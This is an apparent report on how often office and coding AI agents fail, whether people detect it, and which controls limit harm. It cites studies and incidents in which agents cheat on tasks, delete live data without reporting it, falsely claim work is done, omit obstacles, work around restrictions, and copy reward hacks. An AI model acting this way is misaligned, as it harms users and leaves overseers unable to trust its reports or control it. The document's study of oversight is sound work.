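All three models in that experiment belonged to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, so the results can't show how much models from different companies vary. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, covers a wider range of models. One of its tests measures how often agents running on 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks.

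In the test that Faisal (2026) describes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, cheating means fooling the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, or crossing a boundary. The test has 25 scenarios, and each model attempts every variant five times. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

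OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%. The four models whose weights anyone can download ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%. Small differences between models could be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the lowest and highest rates can't be.

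Models from the same company can behave very differently. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs, about an eighth as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash. This matters to the accounts clerk because office platforms often choose the model for their users. If a platform moved the invoice agent to a cheaper model, the agent could start taking shortcuts even though the clerk had changed nothing.

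A model that never cheats can still misread an invoice, and an ordinary office task may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than the test does. Cheating rates of 0.8% or 62.8% are therefore not estimates of the share of invoices the agent would mishandle. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

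The choice of model probably affects how often an agent cheats more than how often it misses requirements the builder didn't state. When Deng and colleagues replaced the mid-range model with a stronger one, the old flaws returned just as often. A better model may be more honest about a task and still not know what the builder forgot to mention. An engineer who uses the same model as the clerk faces the same risk that it will cheat, but is more likely to have chosen the model deliberately and restricted what it can delete.

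### Spreadsheets that AI builds

Spreadsheets built by AI would allow the most direct comparison with the older research, because researchers could count the wrong cells as Panko did with students' spreadsheets. Published scores don't include that count. Thorne's 2025 benchmark, FLARE, is now mainly of historical interest. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77% on Vals AI's modelling test, but the score is for the quality of the work, so it doesn't mean that 23% of the cells were wrong.

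A better test would give the same new problem to a group of accountants and to several AI models, then count wrong cells and wrong final figures for both. The wall problem is no longer suitable because the models have probably seen the answer. They would probably do well on a similar problem, since some of the students overlooked a number in a short paragraph and current models rarely do. At work, though, somebody has to write the description of the problem, and a model can't use a number that the writer left out.

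### Two incidents from 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software companies and isn't a programmer, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a coding platform. He wrote on X that the agent had deleted the application's live database, with records on more than 1,200 executives, despite instructions to make no more changes. The agent also told him that the data couldn't be restored, which was wrong. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the platform would start separating test and live databases automatically.

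Lemkin hadn't built the agent, but like the invoice clerk, he was a non-engineer giving plain-language instructions to an agent that could alter live records. An engineer would probably have had the agent work on a copy of the database. That would have limited the damage, but it wouldn't have made the model more likely to follow instructions.

The second incident affected many builders at once. Deng and colleagues cite an official vulnerability record from 2025 about websites made with Lovable, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The sites' databases had inadequate rules on who could read which records, so strangers could get users' data without logging in. Microsoft's Power Apps portals had exposed data through a similar gap four years earlier. A site with this fault looks normal to its builder, who is logged in and expects to see the data.

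Collections of incidents can't show how often agents go wrong, because nobody knows how many ran without trouble. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It leaves out ordinary mistakes, such as misreading an invoice.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is a much larger collection, with 3,607 complaints that users posted online. Nobody has verified the complaints, and a language model sorted them into categories, classing 622 (17.2%) as destructive actions. Across the whole collection, about 41% of incidents did no real damage and 3.4% did severe or irreversible harm. People are more likely to post about dramatic failures, so the share of serious incidents among all agent errors is probably lower. The published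 complaints come from GitHub, Hacker News and LessWrong, where programmers are much more common than non-engineers, so engineers' agents evidently take destructive actions too.

### Do engineers' agents do better?

Many engineers report frequent problems with agents. Temporal's *State of Development 2026* (2026) is based on a survey of 550 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Britain. According to Enterprise DNA's summary of the results, 80% use agents daily and 41% hit problems daily. Temporal sells software meant to make agents more reliable, so it has a reason to emphasise failures.

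Clutch measured problems that had happened at least once, and a daily problem is far more frequent than that. Even so, the two surveys don't show that engineers' agents are worse, because someone who works with agents all day gives them more chances to fail, probably on harder tasks than summarising a document.

Engineers may also be better at noticing failures. University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* describes a survey by Sinch, a communications software company, in which 74% of large enterprises had withdrawn or shut down an agent, rising to 81% among those with mature governance. The explanation given is that these organisations can see when something breaks. If so, a firm that monitors its agents well may report more failures than one that doesn't, even if its agents are better. A survey comparing engineers with non-engineers would have the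 same problem.

How often these agents go wrong probably depends on the kind of error. If an engineer and a clerk give the same model the same clear invoice, it should misread the amount about equally often for both. The engineer is more likely to catch the mistake with an automatic check, and should also leave fewer lasting faults in the agent's permissions and failure handling. The engineer has the least advantage in knowledge of the job, and the clerk may even do better there. For example, an engineer who has never worked in accounts might not think of part-deliveries.

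## Can people tell when an agent has failed?

In an October 2026 experiment, programmers working with an AI coding agent fixed 28 of the 71 faults that researchers had hidden in its code, and they were usually confident about the code they got wrong. Researchers have also planted faults in many spreadsheet experiments.

### Faults that pass the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. Participants asked an agent to write the code, and could then read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. Two of the six pieces of code were correct. Two had a visible fault, which made an automatic check fail and came with a comment pointing to the problem. The other two had a silent fault and passed the check.

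Nobody could hand in code that failed the check, so the visible faults were hard to ignore. The instructions also warned that the check covered only basic functions and that passing it didn't guarantee correct code.

In one silent fault, a program that totalled members' bills ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal the fault, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

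| Self-rated skill in Python | People | Silent faults fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

Each person faced two silent faults, and beginners succeeded on 2 of 12 tasks while advanced programmers succeeded on 8 of 14. One more success would have raised the beginners' rate to 25%. The link between skill and success is statistically significant (p = 0.041), but the size of the gaps between groups is very uncertain. Experience with AI agents had no detectable relationship with success. Over years of using spreadsheets, people likewise learned more about the software's features than about how to check their work.

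In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where participants failed to fix a silent fault, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the fault. It also varied little between tasks, averaging 4.50 for the billing fault, which nine of 12 people fixed, and 4.08 for a fault in a timetable program, which only one of 12 fixed.

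Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, and these ratings were more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent fault and missed the other. On average, they rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher on the task where they fixed the fault. They gave the ratings after the task, so finding the fault may have made them feel more thorough. Even so, asking people whether they checked more carefully than usual seems more useful than asking whether they are sure.

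### Where the checking went wrong

Hardly anyone relied on the automatic check alone. This is how far participants got with each silent fault:

| Furthest point reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Made a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but didn't recognise it | 5 |
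| Recognised the fault but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the fault | 28 |

The most common failure was checking without a specific problem in mind. One participant copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle unusual cases, leaving the agent to decide what those were. By contrast, another participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the program treated uppercase and lowercase letters the same, tried it and found the fault. The invoice clerk, like the first participant, could make only general checks because they had forgotten about part-deliveries.

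After three tasks, participants saw how well their own solutions had worked. In the second round they fixed 51.4% of silent faults, up from 27.8% in the first. Panko called for a similar test of feedback in 2003. Average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09, so any narrowing of the gap between confidence and results came from better results. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

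A visible failure may also make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came right after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

Python exercises in a laboratory differ from office work. One participant admitted to putting in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes. More importantly, even the beginners could read and write simple scripts, so people who can't code at all would probably do worse with an application they had vibe-coded. As *FlowCheck* (2026) points out, conventional software tests require users to think of the test cases and write the expected results as code.

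The prediction is less clear for the invoice agent. The clerk doesn't need to know Python to see that an order has been closed with 40 chairs still undelivered. If the advanced programmers were helped by knowing what the right result looks like, the clerk could judge ledger entries fairly well, provided they look at them.

### Are agents harder to check than spreadsheets?

Participants fixed 39% of the silent faults, whereas people working alone to inspect spreadsheets find about 60% of errors. But spreadsheet inspectors know their job is to find errors, while these participants were trying to finish a piece of code. In that respect, the participants were more like the students who rechecked their own wall models, few of whom fixed their errors.

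*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer comparison. The study used an agent that searched the web to answer questions and recorded its steps in text and screenshots. Twelve employees of a technology company each judged whether eight finished answers were right, and half of the answers were wrong. They saw four answers with the ordinary record and four with a new display that listed the question's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

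Judging by the published averages, participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, or 54%. That is close to the spreadsheet rate, although the tasks differ too much for a precise comparison. With the new display, people who correctly rejected an answer took 230 seconds on average, down from 271. But those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident about it, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that green tick marks beside the requirements contributed to this, because the display showed a tick whenever the agent had recorded a requirement as met, even if it wasn't.

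An earlier study in the same paper shows how an agent's assumptions can mislead people. Participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three worked out the right answer.

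The agent's guessed price was one step in a long record that many participants found tedious to read. In a spreadsheet, the guess would at least have been in a cell where an inspector could question it. In another of the studies, participants often accepted wrong answers because the agent's overall process seemed reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still use the wrong number.

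### Which failures people notice

These experiments cover coding and web searches, but agents can fail in many other ways. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) lists 23 kinds of failure, drawn from 163,487 Reddit posts about agents. The list covers failures in how an agent carries out a task, such as exceeding its instructions or claiming to have done something it hadn't, and excludes tasks that were too hard for it. A language model found such failures in 4,367 posts, but it missed about a third of the failures in a test sample. Like other collections of complaints, these posts can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

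The researchers therefore asked 73 experienced users about the failures directly. Each person read descriptions of five kinds of failure, so 14 to 17 people rated each kind.

| Kind of failure | Raters who had experienced it |
|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user despite contrary evidence | 15 of 17 |
| Excessive flattery or apology | 13 of 16 |
| Sounding more certain than it should | 13 of 17 |
| Running on without making progress | 11 of 17 |
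| Getting around a security control | 5 of 17 |
| Appearing to succeed without meeting the user's real goal | 4 of 17 |
| Exposing private information | 1 of 14 |

The failures at the top of the table are easy to see in an agent's replies. Those at the bottom can happen without users seeing them, and users can only report what they noticed. The 1 in 14 figure for exposed information could therefore mean that exposure is rare or that it usually goes unnoticed.

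Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it was to notice. They tended to rate the more serious kinds as harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61). These included getting around security controls, taking a major step without asking and falsely reporting that work was done. If the pattern is real, the problems users complain about most are a poor guide to which ones could do the most harm.

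However, these ratings are opinions about noticeability, and nobody measured what users had missed. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who only considered it plausible. More of the people rating a common failure have experienced it, so this difference alone could produce part of the correlation. The sample was also mostly technical, with 45% of participants in software engineering and 32% in research.

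People also have trouble recalling failures. Before reading any descriptions, participants tried to recall a time when an agent had let them down, and only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the kind being studied. None mentioned flattery, although 13 of the 16 people who later rated it said they had experienced it. A company that asks staff to report problems with their agents will probably hear about only some of the ones they have seen.

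### Why people stop looking

Anyone watching an agent closely has to read its work almost as fast as it produces it, which defeats much of the purpose of using one. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers in mid-2025 and found that they rarely watched agents at work. Most of their checking came afterwards, and they relied on four shortcuts:

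- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output for anything that looked wrong.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know well.

One developer who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier released a feature written in it after reading every line. "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works," the developer said.

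Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and the shortcuts are often sensible. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which are easier to check afterwards, and some still read every line when the code was important. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company, so other workplaces may differ. But a silent failure can get past all of these shortcuts. An invoice agent might plan to "match each invoice to its order and update the ledger," then report that it processed 40 invoices. Both the plan and the report would look fine even if the agent had wrongly closed an order while processing one of the invoices.

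Checking also seems less worthwhile after an agent has done well. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one person said they checked an AI's work at first but became "mindless" once it seemed to be doing a good job. Checking less is reasonable if the later work resembles the early successes. But after a month of full deliveries, the clerk still doesn't know how the agent handles a partial one.

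*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how scrutiny changes over time. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' proposed changes to open-source software, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers left 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of reviews than in the first.

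Yu and colleagues think habit is a more likely explanation than justified trust, mainly because the reviewers wrote fewer comments as they approved more. This argument isn't convincing, because better code would also need fewer comments. They also found that approval of changes written by people fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the same pattern would appear if the agents were improving, and all four of the main agents received updates during 2025. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure the code's quality. A better test would plant similar faults early and late in a reviewer's queue and compare how many the reviewer caught.

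### When approval becomes routine

Many agents ask a person to approve a step before taking it. This lets the person stop a mistake, but only if they understand the request and are still paying attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user approval contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often called "YOLO mode", because the alternative was answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the action would do. For instance, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever commands the file contains.

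These reports show that a documented approval step may not exist in practice, though they can't show how much automatic approval raises the risk. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that users of commercial agents who don't approve actions themselves can often only let another language model review the actions, with little or no control over how it decides.

People may approve an agent's requests often out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep working, and not necessarily because they trust it, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). One person interviewed for the study refused several requests, and the agent then tried another approach. The person couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit they were trying to enforce.

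*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may be saving their attention for when something looks wrong. That works for visible problems but not for silent failures, which give them no reason to interrupt.

The problem is worse when errors are rare, because reviewers have to read more for each error they catch. Suppose the invoice agent drafts 400 supplier emails a month, two of them wrong, and the clerk has to approve each one. At a minute per email, careful reading would take nearly seven hours. If the clerk caught 54% of the errors, as people did with the web agent's answers, that would stop about one bad email a month. A clerk who approved every email unread would save those hours and still be right 398 times out of 400.

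Over time, the clerk may also become worse at checking. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of automation erodes the skills people need to supervise it, an idea that dates from a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Theirs is a position paper that draws largely on research into other kinds of automation, so it doesn't establish how quickly this happens with office agents. The risk seems greatest when the clerk changes jobs, because a successor who has never matched invoices by hand may not know that part-deliveries exist.

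### Problems the agent doesn't report

People who don't watch an agent depend on its report of what it did. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, launched in November 2026, took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

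This matters because an obstacle is often the best clue that something went wrong. If the purchase-order list were missing one night, the invoice agent might enter the bills without matching them and report that it had processed them all. If the report mentioned the missing list, the clerk would know to check that night's entries. The OpenAI result suggests that a newer model can behave better overall and still be harder to supervise in this respect.

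Sometimes an agent's report is false. In one of the Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues collected, an agent reported that it had updated all 15 files, but the user discovered that it had left one unchanged, an error no one could have detected without opening the files.

An agent also can't report a problem it hasn't noticed, and agents, like people, are much better at noticing obvious failures. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested what agents do when a tool goes wrong. When the tool was missing or took too long to respond, the agents treated the result as a problem in about 91% of trials. When it returned a plausible but wrong value, they did so in 58.8%. That figure overstates their ability to spot bad data, because they also treated the result as a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked correctly.

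The user's reaction doesn't reliably show whether an agent has failed, either. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) calls a failure "invisible" when the user doesn't catch or react to it, and notes that the user may seem satisfied and even thank the AI. A platform that measures its agents by complaints or satisfaction scores would count these failures as successes.

### How long did it take the specialists?

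AI companies have far more expertise and better records than an accounts department, but they can also be slow to find out what their agents have done. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model had been making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic notified the police 81 days later, on 7 October, CBS News reports in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

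The police had marked the tip as spam, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. The 81 days include both detection and reporting, so Anthropic may have known about the tip for part of that time.

The tip was one of several incidents that Anthropic described that month in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

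The comparison with office workers isn't exact, because Anthropic runs far more agents than an accounts department does and evaluations are partly meant to reveal bad behaviour. The case still supports the prediction that agents' errors will often come to light late. It doesn't support the other half, that someone other than the builder will usually find them, because Anthropic itself told the police. The recipient had treated the tip as junk and had no reason to trace it to an AI company. A supplier who gets an odd email from the invoice agent might ignore it too, and then the clerk would learn of the mistake only by reading what the agent had sent.

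## Which controls work for agents that employees build?

People often miss an agent's mistakes or learn of them late, so the most useful controls are probably those that limit harm even when nobody notices a mistake. The table ranks the main controls on that basis. The ranking is a judgement, because no study has compared them all.

| Control | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Tested on a simulated agent |
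| Reversible actions and logs | Recovery tested on agents' tools; effect on harm untested |
| Safe platform defaults | One kind tested on coding agents; the rest inferred from earlier tools |
| Reconciliation with an independent record | Inferred from earlier tools; a similar check tested on AI-written drafts |
| Review in proportion to criticality | Inferred from earlier tools; AI reviewers tested separately |
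| Registers of agents with named owners | Only advised |
| Training and written policy | Inferred from earlier tools, where warnings had little effect |

### Removing a permission works better than asking

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested permissions on 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, were overreach because they went beyond the assigned task.

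One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

The third group blocked only 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% in the first group and 54% in the second. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. In the second group, the model referred all seven overreach actions to a person every time, but people still approved 46% of them. The "never" rules blocked all 31 overreach actions they covered, as they were designed to.

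Participants in the experiment had nothing real at stake, and some of the overreach was harmless. For example, they approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight 98 times out of 109, and many travellers would welcome such a call. Yan also assigned the last recruits only to the third group, so the comparison wasn't fully random. Still, the experiment is the best evidence available on non-engineers, and it suggests that withholding a permission from an agent protects people better than an approval prompt they can answer too quickly.

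Letting an agent draft emails but not send them is a compromise, because the employee still has to approve each draft by sending it, and that approval may become routine.

Limits also need to be enforced outside the model. In Yan's test, a model sorted an agent's tools into categories so that rules could apply to them, and a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes a report by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, based on interviews with 154 executives. The report gives similar advice, warning that agents can "misinterpret or work around" rules embedded in them. An account that blocks payments above £1,000 is therefore a stronger control than an instruction telling the agent not to make them.

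### Undoing what an agent did

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools that agents use into five levels of reversibility. In experiments with files and databases, they found that recovery depended on whether anyone had saved the earlier state and on what had changed since. For 118 of the 481 tools they could compare, the tool's description implied a different level from the one they assigned. Their ratings are a draft, but builders shouldn't assume that an "update" can be reversed. They did not test whether any of this reduces harm in real use.

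Few systems can undo an agent's work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27. Most rollback restores the agent's own memory or workflow, and even fewer systems can reverse a payment or a deletion.

A log helps people find what to undo if it records the changes themselves. An agent's explanation is a poor substitute. Grossman and Hsu (2026), in *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis*, had Anthropic's Excel add-in build models for five business problems, including Panko's wall. The models were correct, except that Claude had changed a data value in the largest problem. When asked why, it said the change made the calculation more stable. Grossman, who teaches optimisation, didn't believe this, but someone without that background might well have. A log of the old and new values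 would have shown the change without relying on Claude's explanation.

### Safer defaults

A default protects people who have never heard of the risk, as the changed default in Microsoft's Power Apps probably did. The closest test on agents is the vibe-coding experiment by Deng and colleagues, in which known flaws returned less than half as often when agents had standing security instructions. A platform could add such instructions to every agent without asking the builder.

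Evidence from spreadsheets is also encouraging. *Kale* (2026) compared Google Sheets with a spreadsheet program redesigned to prevent common accidents when people rearrange data. In four of seven comparisons, the new program eliminated errors that occurred more than half the time in Sheets. But its way of sorting caused new errors for two participants, so a platform should test a safer default before imposing it on everyone.

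Some agent platforms already restrict risky actions by default. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before acting in the real world, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Yan's results suggest that refusal is the most dependable of these three controls.

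### Comparing the work with an independent record

Reconciliation has the best record among everyday spreadsheet controls, and one experiment suggests why it should also work for agents. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had an AI model review short AI-written briefs and limited how many figures the model could look up in the original source. Some of the briefs contained one wrong figure, such as another company's result.

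| Lookups allowed | Wrong figures caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 (enough for every line) | 100% |

There were only 25 faulty briefs at each level, and the reviewer knew how often errors occurred. Still, a reviewer who sees only a plausible number cannot tell that it belongs to another company, and neither could a person.

Ordinary software may be enough when the person checking knows what to compare. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) tested whether a language model could find flaws planted in 24 medical prediction models by sending them test cases. The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts, while a fixed script found all 24 flaws. The script had an advantage because it included a list of established risk factors. A firm has the same advantage with invoices because it already knows that payments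 should match orders and deliveries.

### How much review is worth paying for?

Nobody has time to check everything an agent does, so it helps to know when a check saves more time than it takes. *Counting the Bandages* puts a full check of a brief at 27 minutes and the time lost to a missed error at 600 minutes, so checking every brief saves time if more than 4.5% of them are wrong (27 ÷ 600).

The invoice agent was assumed to make an error in 0.5% of runs. Suppose a check takes one minute and catches 54% of errors, the same share that people caught in a web agent's answers. Catching one error then takes about 370 checks on average, or 370 minutes. At £20 an hour, that time costs roughly £120, so checking is worthwhile if an error would cost more than that. The clerk can reasonably skip checking a £40 stationery bill but not a £4,000 one.

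People who review agents' work also need testing. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the output to see whether reviewers still catch them. The suggestion is untested, but it would let an organisation measure what share of those errors its own reviewers catch.

### Can a second AI model do the checking?

AI reviewers cost little and now find many errors. In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), an AI judge read records of customer-service agents at work and detected 80% to 89% of the planted faults, depending on the type of business. No comparable experiment has used agents that office workers built.

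Models can also check an agent's instructions. *SkillSpec* (2026) audited "skills", reusable packages of instructions and code for agents, and confirmed 763 defects in 239 of them, nearly half of those examined. About 61% of the defects it reported proved real, so someone has to weed out the false reports. A defect in the text doesn't always cause problems when the agent runs, as the title of *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) states.

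An agent should probably not review its own instructions. *Arbiter* (2026) argues that an agent given contradictory instructions follows one of them without flagging the conflict, which makes it a bad judge of whether they conflict. Even a separate model may not notice that a rule is missing, such as the one for part-deliveries.

Tests on documents suggest that such gaps are the main weakness of AI reviewers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best of 11 AI systems caught 71, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. In one, Litvak removed a paper's statement that it reported every measure and exclusion, and no system flagged its absence. Combining all 11 systems would also produce a great many comments, and Litvak didn't measure how many were false alarms.

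Spreadsheet checks show a related weakness. *Can a Large Language Model Quality Control a Health Economic Model?* (2026) reports that a general-purpose model found most planted errors but missed 14. Each was a valid formula with a believable result, and only an outside source could have exposed it. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) instead tested how well models answer professionals' questions about large workbooks. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, got everything right in 38.3% of attempts. That understates how well models do on ordinary questions, because the task writers started from work that AI had failed at. In the four failures that Garre and colleagues examined closely, each answer left out evidence that was in the file.

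Models and people may miss different errors, but the evidence is indirect because no 2026 study has given both the same faulty spreadsheets or agent instructions. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) compared human and AI reviewers' comments on research papers and found that only 23% of the paragraphs criticised by either group were criticised by both. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and models tried to spot fake images in legal evidence. Four models tended to be right and wrong about the same images (correlations of 0.66 to 0.84), but each model's correlation with people was only 0.26 to 0.34.

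A person and a model together should therefore catch more errors than two similar models. Omissions are the exception, because both have trouble detecting them, but a colleague who has handled invoices is still the reviewer most likely to ask about part-deliveries.

How an organisation sets up AI review also matters. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model audited up to ten documents at a time reasonably well, but its performance collapsed at 48. Failed downloads may partly explain this, because the model had to fetch the documents from the web. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) studied AI auditors at the end of a chain of agents. They rarely raised a problem that no earlier agent had raised. With Claude models, the auditor assigned blame in 62.6% of cases where nothing was wrong but an agent had raised a false alarm, and in only 40.4% of cases with a real defect. A reviewer might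 do better if it saw the agent's work without the other agents' opinions.

### A rejected cheat can still spread

Rejecting bad work doesn't always stop other agents from copying it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments in which agents solved programming problems. Each problem had one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to pass a test and told them to report any task they couldn't complete.

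When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of each other's work, and 94% of those that saw a cheat the system had accepted went on to cheat. After Vaid added an AI reviewer, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats in the record (34%) then cheated.

The reviewer kept bad code from being accepted, but other agents could still learn from the rejected code. Marking an accepted cheat as reversed after an audit also helped only partly, cutting copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings worked well if they came early. When the record didn't show whether a cheat had been accepted, a warning from an honest agent cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. After the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

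Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The task was also unusual because no honest solution could pass, which gives agents more reason to copy another agent's cheat than they would have in most office work. Cheating seemed to depend on what an agent could currently see. When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the predecessor's exposure to cheating made little difference.

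When office agents share a folder or memory, the obvious precaution is to delete rejected work as well as label it. Vaid proposes this as a question for future research, so nobody yet knows how well it works.

### Can organisations see and stop their agents?

Most advice on employee-built agents starts with keeping a register of them. Zeltser's *Security Governance at the Speed of Vibe Coding* recommends recording each tool's owner, data and permissions, finding tools automatically instead of relying on staff to declare them, and reviewing a tool when its owner changes jobs. The advice is sensible, but no study has compared firms with and without a register.

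Vendors now sell products that find and keep track of agents. In November 2025, Microsoft announced Agent 365, which includes a registry of a company's agents. The security company Okta offers a tool that looks for agents the IT department hasn't approved. A registry built into one platform may still miss an agent that someone runs from a personal account.

No good figure exists for the share of employee-built agents that security teams can see. The closest evidence is Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), a survey of 292 executives and 492 office workers who use AI. While 90% of the executives were confident they could see which AI tools their organisation used, 52% of the workers had used one without approval. Both can be true, since a company can see a tool it never approved. Okta also sells security software, so it benefits if companies feel exposed.

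ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, has less commercial interest, though its data cover AI systems in general. ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) reports that 56% of the more than 3,400 professionals polled didn't know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 32% thought it would take an hour at most. IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* (2026) adds that 39% didn't know whether a documented shutdown process existed. These figures reflect respondents' beliefs rather than the results of drills, and some respondents may not be the people who would know. The published findings don't include how many firms could reverse what an agent had already done.

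Strict controls can make it harder for a company to see which agents its employees are building. Markovic reports that some firms in the AWS interviews still applied reviews designed for six-month projects to work that took days, and that some teams stopped asking for permission when approval took longer than the experiment. In Okta's survey, 57% of those who used unapproved tools said the approval process was too slow or difficult, while only 6% said they hadn't known they needed approval.

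That last figure suggests that training and written policy may have limited effect, since most of these workers already knew the rule. Clearer policies might still help, because 57% of the workers found their company's policy unclear, hard to find or missing. Practical training that shows builders their own mistakes, as in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, may be more useful than reminders.

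### Legal duties

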